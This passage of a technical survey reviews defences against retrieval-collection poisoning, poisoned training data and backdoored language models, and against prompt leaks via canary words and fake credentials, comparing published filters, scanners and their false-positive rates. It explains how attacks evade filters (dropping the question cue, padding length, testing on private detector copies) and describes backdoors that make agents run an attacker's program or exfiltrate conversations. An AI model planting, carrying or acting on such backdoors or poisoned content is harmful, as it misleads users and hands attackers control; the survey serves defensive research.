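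Both tests gave the attacker information that a real attacker might not have. Nasr and colleagues' search used the detector's score and decision, and BrowseSafe-Adapt could review each run and try again from the same starting point. Someone who plants a web page may never learn whether an agent read it. Nasr and colleagues assumed, as is usual in security research, that the attacker knows how the defence works, so their results are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

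However, hiding the detector's score is unlikely to be enough on its own. Participants in the competition beat every challenge without knowing whether a detector was running, although they could watch the agent work. Neither study tested an attacker who saw only whether the final goal succeeded, which would be more realistic for a planted web page.

Repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to notice the attack. If a detector caught each revised attempt with an independent probability of 20%, an attacker who made 17 attempts would have a 98% chance of setting off at least one alarm. An operator who linked those attempts to one account or website could then block it. This works only if someone picks out the real alarm among the false ones and the attacker practises on the operator's own system. But anyone can download Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard or PIGuard and test attacks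 on a private copy without alerting the operator.

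## Filters for poisoned retrieval collections

A poisoned document in a retrieval collection may contain a fluent false statement and no instruction. Filters therefore look for other signs, such as odd wording, repetition among the retrieved passages or an unusually strong effect on the answer. Several filters have done very well in published tests, though partly because of how researchers built the poisoned passages.

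### How a planted passage changes an answer

PoisonedRAG, a widely used attack by Zou and colleagues, uses separate steps to get a passage retrieved and to get the model to accept it. A language model writes several short passages supporting the attacker's answer. The attack's code then puts the target question at the start of each passage, which brings the passage's embedding close to the question's. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) cites a success rate of over 90% with five passages per question.

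In an independent benchmark, Zhang and colleagues measured lower success rates for PoisonedRAG than originally reported. The attack succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions, a public set of search queries with answers in Wikipedia, and between 65% and 91% of the time on four other datasets. Zhang and colleagues think the difference is mainly due to the language model used. The success rate on Natural Questions fell to 11% when they added more passages with the correct answer to the collection, and to 3% when they added even more.

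Later attacks need only one poisoned passage. CorruptRAG presents the false answer as a correction of outdated information, and AuthChain adds dates and signs of authority. Genuine updates have the same features, so a filter that treats corrections as suspicious would flag them too.

One PoisonedRAG passage is often enough too. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested the attack on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions usually require facts from more than one passage. The attacker's answer appeared in 17 of Llama 3 8B's responses with no poisoning, in 60 with one planted passage per question and in 96 with five. They then reran those 96 questions with one planted passage at a time, and for each question at least one passage was enough by itself to produce the attacker's answer.

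### What each filter looks for

The oldest approach measures perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens and P is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 30 means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 30 equally likely tokens each time. Some attacks search for strings of tokens that make the retriever select a passage, and these strings often look like gibberish and have high perplexity. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) found in *RAGPart & RAGMask* that a perplexity filter catches such passages but cannot distinguish fluent poisoned passages from harmless ones.

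RAGuard, a filter by Cheng and colleagues, splits each passage in half and compares how predictable the halves are. It also checks whether the passage is unusually similar to the question. A passage that starts with the question itself is likely to stand out on both checks.

Other filters compare the retrieved passages with each other. PoisonedRAG's five passages all support the same false answer, so they tend to be alike. A duplicate filter removes exact copies and passages with nearly identical embeddings. TrustRAG clusters the passages and removes those that are too similar in embedding and wording. It then prompts the model to resolve conflicts between the remaining passages and what the model learned in training. RAGDefender also clusters the passages, but it estimates how many are poisoned and removes that many of the most similar ones.

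Filters can also look for contradictions between passages. ReliabilityRAG uses a small model to judge whether each pair of passages conflicts, then keeps the largest set with no conflicts. This works if most of the passages are genuine. If five planted passages agree with each other and the genuine ones are fewer or less consistent, the filter will keep the planted ones.

Kumar and Sahaym ran these filters on poisoned collections of general, medical, financial and legal text. The last column of the table shows the false-positive rate, counted per passage and averaged over the four.

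| Filter | How it sets its threshold | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 99th percentile of scores for clean passages | 0.3% |
| RAGuard | Outermost 2.5% of clean scores at each end it checks | 9.8% |
| Duplicate filter | Not calibrated on clean passages | 3.9% |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage | Fixed similarity cut-offs of 0.88 and 0.25 | 24.4% |
| RAGDefender | Removes its estimated number of poisoned passages | 5.7% |
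| ReliabilityRAG's contradiction filter | Fixed cut-off of 0.5 for a conflict | 42.0% |

The effect of a fixed cut-off can vary widely between collections. TrustRAG's clustering stage removed 1.4% of the clean medical passages but 66.5% of the clean financial ones.

TRACE looks for words with a strong influence on the answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, calculate the influence of each token as

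influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x₁ … xₙ)‖

where xᵢ is the token's embedding, the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to xᵢ, and y is a fixed opening to an answer, "Yes, the answer is:". A large value means that a small change to the token would noticeably change how likely the model is to begin answering in this way. TRACE finds the five most influential tokens in each passage, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question, and joins neighbouring tokens into phrases. It keeps a phrase if it recurs in enough of the passages. If four of five passages named Tim Cook as the chief executive of OpenAI, "Tim Cook" would probably be one such phrase. TRACE then repeats the calculation with the phrase in place of y, and raises an alarm if influential words recur again.

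Each threshold is the number of retrieved passages in which a word must recur. With five passages retrieved, thresholds of three in the first step and two in the second gave recall above 90% on nearly all of the six models tested. Thresholds of four in both steps brought the false-positive rate below 10%, but an operator would not get both results at once because they come from different settings. In an intermediate setting, TRACE averaged 88.1% recall and a 13.2% false-positive rate on three of the models. If one question in 1,000 met a poisoned set of passages, about one alarm in 150 would be real. The researchers therefore recommend TRACE only for initial screening.

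Genuine passages also agree with each other, and when at least three of them supported the correct answer, TRACE's false-positive rate rose to 39.2%, although that test used only 17 sets of passages. TRACE also needs access to the model's internals, and the researchers did not validate it on single-passage attacks.

Two other types of defence use different evidence. RevPRAG analyses the model's internal activations, and some systems weight passages by the estimated trustworthiness of their source.

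### A cue left by the attack's code

A filter tested on PoisonedRAG may learn to recognise the question at the start of each passage rather than anything about the false claim. In October 2026, Kumar and Sahaym tested this using the Natural Questions passages released with PoisonedRAG. They ran each filter on the passages as the attack's code inserts them, then again with only the question deleted.

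The retriever still selected 93% of the shortened passages for their target questions, down from 99% before shortening. RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, and its miss rate rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. For comparison, the table also includes a detector Kumar and Sahaym built that checks little more than whether the passage contains the question word for word.

| Filter | Miss rate with question | Miss rate without question | FPR with question | FPR without question |
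|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| Duplicate filter | 67.8% | 98.9% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage | 0% | 7.0% | 14.9% | 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| ReliabilityRAG's contradiction filter | 93.5% | 86.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| Question match only | 0% | 88.2% | 2.5% | 2.3% |

The question match caught all the original poisoned passages at a false-positive rate of 2.5%, a result no published filter in the table equalled. A near-perfect score on this attack is therefore no evidence that a filter can recognise misinformation.

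TrustRAG and RAGDefender lost much less because they rely on similarity between passages, and the five passages still resembled each other without the question. That similarity also comes from how PoisonedRAG works, and an attacker who plants only one passage doesn't create it.

Many published results may have the same weakness. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 evaluations of defences against retrieval poisoning. Eight verifiably used poisoned passages that contained the target question. Five used passages that lacked the question but had another giveaway, such as a fragment repeated up to ten times. In one of these five, word count alone separated poisoned from clean passages with an AUROC of 0.999. Two used passages with neither cue, and the other six were not described in enough detail to tell.

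Twelve of the 21 papers gave no false-positive rate at the threshold they deploy. That count seems to include two that gave a partial or nominal figure. Only one paper reported a ranking measure such as AUROC. Three tested passages without the question but reported only attack success at one threshold, so a reader can't tell whether a filter had lost its ability to rank passages or just needed a different threshold.

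### Passage length and the wrong threshold

Length can also help identify poisoned passages. In the medical collection, every poisoned passage was shorter than nearly all of the clean ones, and a detector that only counted words caught them all with no false alarms. Kumar and Sahaym's own classifier, trained on features that included length and overlap with the question, was also perfect on this collection.

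They then padded the poisoned passages to ordinary lengths. In one version, they padded with shuffled words from clean text, because coherent sentences might have made the passages look more legitimate. The classifier's AUROC was still 0.953, but at its deployed threshold it missed 98.6% of the poisoned passages. With the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, it would have missed 32.1%. The classifier had learned to treat short passages as suspicious, so padding lowered the poisoned passages' scores far below the deployed threshold, though most still scored higher than clean passages. TrustRAG's clustering stage, which gives no score, missed none of the poisoned passages before padding and 82.7% after.

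An operator can partly correct a threshold that has become wrong by resetting it from the scores of clean passages. In a similar test, this reduced the classifier's miss rate from 98.3% to 75.0% and raised its false-positive rate by about 1.5 percentage points. Resetting the threshold doesn't help once the classifier's scores no longer separate poisoned passages from clean ones. When the researchers removed both the question and the length cue from the medical passages, the classifier's AUROC was 0.503, about the same as guessing.

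Removing cues can also weaken the attack. The retriever selected only 18% of the medical passages with both cues removed, so most could no longer affect an answer. On Natural Questions, however, passages edited to resemble real ones in style and length were still retrieved 86.2% of the time, and the classifier missed 94.8% of them.

### How far these results apply

Kumar and Sahaym used four small collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents each, with 40 test questions per collection and one retriever. They wrote the poisoned passages for three of the collections from published templates and re-implemented most of the filters. Because of an error in one re-implementation, an earlier draft reported a false-positive rate of 94.5% for a filter on medical text. The corrected rate was 3.5%.

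The deletion test on Natural Questions is the strongest part of the work because it used the attackers' own text, but its 93% retrieval rate may not hold in a larger collection. In another test, the researchers used the passages that a different retriever, Contriever, had selected in the PoisonedRAG experiments. An average of 4.79 of the five poisoned passages reached the top five with the question included, but only 2.40 did without it. Including the question makes poisoned passages easier to retrieve as well as easier to filter, so an attacker who leaves it out gets fewer of them retrieved.

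Kumar and Sahaym propose publishing two figures to show when a test may be too easy: the share of poisoned passages that contain the target question word for word, and the share whose length falls between the 5th and 95th percentiles of clean passages. These figures predicted which of the four collections would give near-perfect results. They were much less reliable for individual combinations of collection, attack and filter, pointing in the wrong direction in 40 of 90 cases.

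Perplexity filtering also had little effect in the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. On Natural Questions, it reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 60%. A filter that looks for unusually large embeddings reduced it to 61%. TrustRAG, including its later stage, reduced it to 5% and kept the success rates of all 13 attacks tested at 6% or less.

TrustRAG's low figures come partly from removing a lot of text. Kumar and Sahaym ran the released code of its clustering stage on PoisonedRAG's passages with the question included, and it removed every retrieved passage for 84 of 100 questions. This stops the attack but leaves the model with no documents to answer from. In the benchmark, the Phantom attack had no success on Natural Questions, and 99% of answers were correct without a defence, compared with 82% with TrustRAG. This suggests that TrustRAG substantially reduces accuracy even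 when the attack doesn't work.

### One poisoned passage or five

Some detectors use the retriever's similarity scores instead of the text. Dahal and Xiong tested two such detectors, which check for a large gap between the retrieved passages' scores or an unusually wide spread in them. They used 500 questions with clean passages to set each detector's threshold at a 1% false-positive rate. If a detector flagged the retrieved set, the system did not answer.

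| Dataset | Planted passages per question | Score gap | Score spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 59 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 0 of 96 | 0 of 96 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 32 of 64 | 36 of 64 |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 1 of 92 | 1 of 92 |

The table shows how many of the responses containing the attacker's answer each detector would have stopped. A single planted passage usually matches the question much more closely than the four genuine passages retrieved with it, so its score stands out. With five planted passages on HotpotQA, all five retrieved passages were poisoned for every question, and their scores were similarly high, so none stood out. Both detectors' AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.46. Even at a 20% false-positive rate, no detector in the study stopped more than 4 of the 96 responses containing the attacker's answer.

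Dahal and Xiong also tested a detector based on the lowest score in the set, and with five planted passages its AUROC was 0.000. It ranked every poisoned set on the wrong side of every clean one, so reversing the rule would have separated them perfectly. They did not reverse it because that would have meant tuning the detector on the attack. An operator doesn't know in advance how many passages an attacker will plant, and a detector that looked for both patterns would have to be tested again for false alarms.

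The poisoned passages may fill all of the top five only because PoisonedRAG includes the question in them. If Dahal and Xiong's passages began with the question, as the attack's code specifies, removing it might let some genuine passages back into the top five and restore part of the contrast.

Filters that look for repetition have the opposite problem, since they need several planted passages that agree. An operator could run both types, but the score detectors don't reliably catch every attack that uses few passages. In another experiment, Dahal and Xiong wrote passages meant to mislead only when combined with genuine ones. The attacker's answer appeared in 27 of 311 responses, and the score-gap detector stopped 10 of them. With a different retriever, the answer appeared in 18 responses, and no detector stopped any of them.

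*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) describes an attack that uses one fluent passage per question. On Natural Questions, the retriever placed the planted passage in its top ten for 84.6% of questions, and a GPT-4 judge found that the model endorsed the false answer for 57.5%. The planted passages had an average perplexity of 32.4, compared with 28.4 for ordinary ones.

The detectors that Qian tested caught between 8.7% and 34.2% of these passages. A perplexity filter with a cut-off of 50 caught the fewest. About 5% of ordinary passages score above 48.6, so this filter would flag poisoned passages less than twice as often as ordinary ones. Detectors that learn what normal passages look like, including a simplified version of RAGuard, did best. Human reviewers also missed most of the poisoned passages, marking 14.7% of them as suspicious, along with 7.3% of the ordinary ones.

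Qian's attack requires access to a retriever's internals, but passages built for one retriever also reached the top ten results of five others for 64.7% of questions on average.

Qian measured an average perplexity of 412.6 for PoisonedRAG's text, high enough for a simple filter to catch most of it, but Kumar and Sahaym's perplexity filter missed all of it on Natural Questions. The two results probably describe different text, because Qian re-implemented the attack while Kumar and Sahaym used the passages its authors had released. A detection rate for PoisonedRAG can therefore depend on which version of the attack the tester used.

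### Wrong answers that a defence introduces

A defence can stop some attacks and cause new wrong answers elsewhere. To measure both, Dahal and Xiong recorded four answers to each question: with clean and with poisoned passages, and with and without the defence. On the poisoned passages, the net benefit is

N = P − J

where P is the share of questions on which the defence removes the attacker's answer and J is the share on which the answer appears only with the defence. With one planted passage per question on HotpotQA, TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses and introduced it into 20 others, for a net benefit of zero.

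That count came from searching each response for the attacker's answer, a common way to measure attack success. The researchers read the 40 responses and found that 16 of the 20 removals were genuine, but only 6 of the 20 introductions were. In the other 14, TrustRAG mentioned the false answer but questioned or rejected it. The researchers therefore had a language model judge whether each response endorsed the attacker's answer. The table gives the results for 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each.

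| Defence | Responses containing the attacker's answer | Responses endorsing it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 |
| Answering from each passage separately, then combining keywords | 60 | 34 |
| Prompt advising caution about unreliable evidence | 72 | 61 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 |

TrustRAG looks useless by one measure and clearly the best by the other. The judge's labels are more informative, although the judge was uncertain about 9 to 13 responses in each row. In a check of 100 responses from the study, people agreed with 64 of the judge's 69 definite labels for endorsement. The prompt advising caution made the model more likely to endorse the false answer, so a defence that sounds harmless can increase the damage.

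Even the better measure doesn't show whether users get correct answers. The judge could not decide whether TrustRAG's answer was correct for 147 of 200 clean questions from HotpotQA and 139 of 200 from Natural Questions. TrustRAG's answers were often long explanations, which are hard to compare with a short reference answer. An operator would need to check answers to its own users' questions before relying on the defence.

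## Poisoned training data and backdoored models

A poisoned document in a training set can leave a permanent backdoor in the model, whereas one in a retrieval collection affects answers only while it stays there. Defenders can try to remove poisoned documents before training or look for the backdoor in the trained model.

### The 250-document experiment

Earlier work assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens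 per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a computing budget. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or twice that amount. The team put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data and ran each combination three times.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model output gibberish after the trigger. The researchers could measure this behaviour during pretraining (the first and longest stage of training, on general text), though an attacker could want more dangerous ones. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

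The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The researchers tested nothing in between, so the threshold for this behaviour could be well below 250.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. With 20 training tokens per parameter, they made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used for the largest one. The attack worked on both models, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller for the largest.

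The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

### What later training does to a backdoor

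Developers train a model further after pretraining, which might remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested this on backdoors other than the gibberish one. More pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Clean fine-tuning almost eliminated the harmful-request backdoor when all the poisoned examples came at the start.

They also simulated safety training by teaching models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut the attack success rate below 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the same method brought it close to zero on a 6.9-billion-parameter model. But these examples targeted the behaviour the attacker had planted, which a real developer wouldn't know. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test realistic post-training, the full sequence of stages that turns a pretrained model into an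 assistant.

A 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did include such a sequence. Hu, Hu and colleagues pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then trained them on clean data to be agents that write computer commands. The backdoor made the agent issue a command to download and run the attacker's program. One trigger was a company's name in a file path, which could appear in a user's request without the attacker's help.

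With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts containing that trigger. The rate was 51.9% for the mid-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. The largest agent's rate was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. A rare string of characters was a much less effective trigger, with a rate of 10.5%.

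A poisoning rate of 0.1% required about 500,000 short documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the success rate was 1.4% in a single training run. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. An amount of poisoned text that reliably plants a simple behaviour can therefore almost entirely fail to plant a more complex one, so 250 documents is not a general threshold. Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective trigger at the lower rate.

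*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite effect of model size, with later training removing more of the poisoning's effect from the largest model than from the smallest. The study poisoned models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with text favouring one company over its rival. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, the largest model chose the favoured company 19.0 percentage points more often than a clean model did, but clean instruction tuning reduced that gap to 2.6 points. For the smallest model, the gap fell from 18.6 points to 7.4. The two studies tested different behaviours, used different poisoned text and measured the effect differently, so it is still unclear when later training removes a backdoor.

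Backdoors from pretraining also exist in models larger than 13 billion parameters. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines language-switching backdoors in models of 1 to 24 billion parameters. It finds that the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that process the trigger overlap with those that normally encode the output language. The paper studies how the trigger works, so it remains open whether 250 documents would be enough to backdoor a model of that size or a frontier model.

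### How much filtering raises the attacker's cost

A training-data filter can tolerate far more false positives than a detector that interrupts users. A filter with a 0.1% false-positive rate would remove about 260 million clean tokens from a 260-billion-token corpus, which should make little difference to the model. If documents average 1,000 tokens and the filter has 90% recall, it would discard about 260,000 clean documents to catch 225 of the 250 poisoned ones. Its precision would be below 0.1%, but nobody has to review the discarded documents.

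The difficulty is recall. If the filter catches each poisoned document independently with probability r, an attacker who needs k documents to get through must publish, on average,

N = k / (1 − r)

| Filter's recall | Documents to publish for 250 to survive |
|---|---|
| No filter | 250 |
| 90% | 2,500 |
| 99% | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 |

An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents to get past a filter that catches 90% of them must publish about ten times as many. Publishing 2,500 gives only about an even chance that at least 250 survive, but publishing 2,800 raises the chance to about 97%.

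The assumption of independence could be wrong in either direction. The documents in the gibberish experiment shared a trigger and a long run of random tokens, so a rule that recognised one would probably catch nearly all of them. But an attacker with a copy of the filter could test documents in advance and publish only those that pass. Then 250 documents would be enough, however high the filter's recall was in tests.

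Publishing a document also doesn't guarantee that it reaches a training set. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance for text posted as a comment on a web page. They found comment systems on 3.4% of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived the filters of an open training-data pipeline. Together, these rates give a 0.13% chance per page, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, or about 6,300 if they tried only pages with comment systems. The researchers posted nothing on real websites, so these estimates don't account for spam protection or moderation.

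Published poison filters vary widely in recall. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 natural-looking poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones and set the filters to flag 2% of the data. Most configurations caught none of the poisoned examples, and the best had an F1 of 0.378. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reports recall above 86% when 10% of the fine-tuning examples for text summarisation were poisoned. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports an average recall of 98.4% on pairs of images and text, while discarding 5.4% of the clean data.

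None of these results covers language model pretraining data. The poisoned shares in the two text-only tests were also more than 10,000 times 0.00016%, and a filter that looks for groups of unusual examples may have much less to find at the lower share. In the agent experiment, the most effective documents stated the trigger and the command in ordinary technical prose, with no fixed format for a filter to match. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need near-perfect recall. Dataset hashes and signed records can help show whether a document has changed, but not whether the original was poisoned.

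### Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models

A company that downloads an open-weight model usually can't inspect its training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that needs only the model's files. The scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training examples, including poisoned ones.

The scanner first gives the model the marker that opens a user's turn, with no question after it. The model continues with text that often resembles its fine-tuning examples. The scanner does this with 510 combinations of sampling settings, some of which produce more varied text than others.

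It then searches the outputs for recurring fragments. It groups outputs that share many short strings of characters, keeps the strings found in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. It takes every run of two, five or ten tokens from the largest group as a candidate trigger.

Next, the scanner puts each candidate x before a few ordinary prompts p and calculates a score, where a lower value means that x looks more like a trigger:

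L(x) = average over p of [γ · L_attn(x, p) + δ · L_ent(x, p) + ζ · L_div(x, p)]

- **L_attn** is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention weights control how much each token draws on earlier ones. With a real trigger, this value tends to be low because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt.
- **L_ent** is based on entropy, the randomness of the model's next-token probabilities. A real trigger often makes the output nearly fixed, so entropy collapses. Extra terms penalise candidates that merely end the answer or make it repeat one token.
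- **L_div** measures how likely the model's usual answer remains once the candidate is present. It is low when the candidate changes the answer.
- **γ, δ and ζ** set the weight of each part.

The scanner tests only the ten lowest-scoring candidates. For backdoors with a fixed output, it adds each candidate to the start of 24 unrelated questions and flags the model if the answers become much more alike. For backdoors that insert security flaws into code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

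Scanners don't always need the exact trigger to expose a backdoor, which makes scanning easier. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of a five-token trigger and found that many still activated the backdoor. In the smallest model they tested, a single token worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate backdoors.

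The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and 5 of 6 with an insecure-code backdoor. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. When it missed a backdoor, the trigger either was not among the recurring fragments or did not score well enough to reach the final ten. It detected 83% of the fixed-output backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 77% for BAIT, an earlier scanner that tries to reconstruct the attacker's chosen output.

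Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, and the true rate could still be as high as about 21%. Even if it were 1%, and one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, only about one alarm in twelve would be real.

The test conditions also favoured memorisation. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, and the scanner's developers did not test backdoors planted during pretraining, where a few hundred poisoned documents among billions of tokens may leave much less memorised text to extract. The developers note that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, and that they focused on triggers with fixed wording.

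Triggers defined by meaning are harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated freely related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used short outputs and a single sampling setting, so it was not a full trial of the scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from a model's internals, already knowing the harmful behaviour. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

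### A trigger with no text to find

A trigger can also be unrelated to the input's content. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used the input's length as the trigger. Language models need each token's position to use word order, and they can learn to recognise long inputs from the same information.

The researchers fine-tuned open models to sort news articles by topic. The poisoned examples were ordinary articles above a certain length, paired with the attacker's chosen answer. The attack success rate averaged 91% with 90 such examples and approached 100% with more. To check the mechanism, the researchers left the text of short articles unchanged but altered the position numbers so that the tokens seemed farther apart. The share of these articles that received the attacker's answer rose from 24%, the normal share for that topic, to 100%.

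An ordinary user can activate a backdoor triggered by conversation length just by continuing to chat. In one test, the backdoor made the model produce a request to email the conversation to an attacker. The model produced the request correctly in 1% of trials with fewer than 500 tokens and 75% of trials with at least 700.

Three existing defences did badly:

- ONION deletes words that a language model finds improbable. At its strictest setting, the attack still succeeded 90.5% of the time, and the small drop came from making some inputs too short to activate the backdoor.
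- BAIT did not flag any of the backdoored models.
- STRIP mixes an input with other texts and checks whether the model's output stays suspiciously constant. It worked only when the added text pushed the input past the length threshold.

Wen and colleagues did not test Microsoft's scanner, which would probably miss this backdoor because it looks for a short phrase and the backdoor doesn't use one. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task did not remove the backdoor. Afterwards, a version of the backdoor that revealed the developer's hidden instructions still succeeded about 40% of the time.

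The researchers think such backdoors could be detected. A tester who suspected that length was the trigger could ask similar questions at different lengths and look for a sudden change in behaviour. The poisoned training examples also contain wrong or inappropriate answers, so a filter that checks whether answers fit their questions might find some of them. Probes that monitor the model as it runs might also work. But each of these tests has to cover the trigger the attacker chose, and length is only one of many possibilities. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) also mentions fragments scattered through a conversation and the act of fine-tuning the model.

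### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker in the paper is a malicious trainer, such as a contractor who builds a model for a client.

One way to backdoor any model uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The trainer adds a signature check to the model, which behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. A client who can only send inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to find a trigger. The method applies in principle to language models, but a client who also has the weights might notice the signature check.

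The other construction remains undetectable even to someone with the weights and the training data. It applies to random-feature learning, in which the trainer draws random features and fits a simple model to them. To plant the backdoor, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers and otherwise follows the agreed method on the agreed data. Ordinary language models learn their features during training, so this proof doesn't cover them.

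In both cases, the attacker needs more control than someone who only publishes web pages has. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned examples can't create the same kind of secrecy. Each label records whether an input should activate the backdoor.

In this argument, the backdoor is a rule that separates triggers from other inputs. If training on m labelled examples installs the rule in a model, the training procedure has learned the rule from m examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker's poisoning can't install it either.

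Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules based on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the rule was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The theorem does not cover attackers who write a rule directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024, or who use the secret key to optimise the poisoned inputs. It is also about reconstructing a trigger rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. It assumes the defender already has labelled examples, including triggers, and a developer with that many triggers would already know about the attack.

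## Canaries and decoys

Filters and scanners have to recognise something the attacker made, such as an instruction, a false passage or a backdoor. Defenders make canaries themselves, so they know exactly what to look for and can often check for it with a simple text match. Four quite different devices are called canaries.

| Device | What the defender plants | What sets off the alarm |
|---|---|---|
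| Canary word | A random string in the system prompt | The string appears in the model's output |
| Honeytoken | A fake credential or a marked document | Someone sends, uses or uploads it |
| Decoy tool | A tool that no legitimate task needs | The agent calls it |
| Test task | A small task with a known answer | The model fails it after reading the input |

### Secret words in the system prompt

Vigil and Rebuff can each put a random string in front of the developer's instructions, enclosed in a fixed pattern of symbols. Vigil's string has 16 characters and changes with every session, and Rebuff's has eight. If the string turns up in an answer, the tool flags a prompt leak, meaning that a user has made the model reveal its instructions.

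Gakh and Bahsi tested these checks on their 11,000 prompts, all of which had made the test chatbot leak its instructions. They report that neither tool's default check detected any of the leaks, although their table lists 1% for Rebuff in four of the eleven groups. The chatbot had revealed its instructions but left out the string. They suggest that the model did not treat a string placed before the instructions as part of them. Putting Vigil's string between two sentences of the instructions didn't help. After trying prompts by hand, they concluded that the model skipped Vigil's string because the symbols around it looked like comment markers in code.

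They then added a line to the instructions in Rebuff's version, telling the model that the string was a secret to include only when someone asked for its instructions. Detection rose to 72% overall, ranging from 41% to 94% depending on the group. The extra line probably caused some false alarms too. With this change, Rebuff as a whole flagged 34 of 1,000 harmless prompts, and its other three checks can account for at most 28 of them.

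The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, and a newer model might treat the string differently. A text match will still fail if the model outputs its instructions in an altered form, such as a translation. A canary word also can't reveal an injection that makes an agent send money without leaking anything.

### Fake credentials

Agents often have passwords and access keys in the same context as web pages and emails, so an attacker can use an injection to request them. A honeytoken is a fake credential placed among the real ones. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) generated fakes by counting how often characters follow one another in real credentials of the same format. They added random noise to the counts to limit how much any single real credential could influence the fakes.

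Their detector scores each answer for signs of a planted credential. To choose the threshold, they used split conformal calibration, which needs only a set of harmless answers and a target false-positive rate α. In its standard form, the threshold is the score ranked

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

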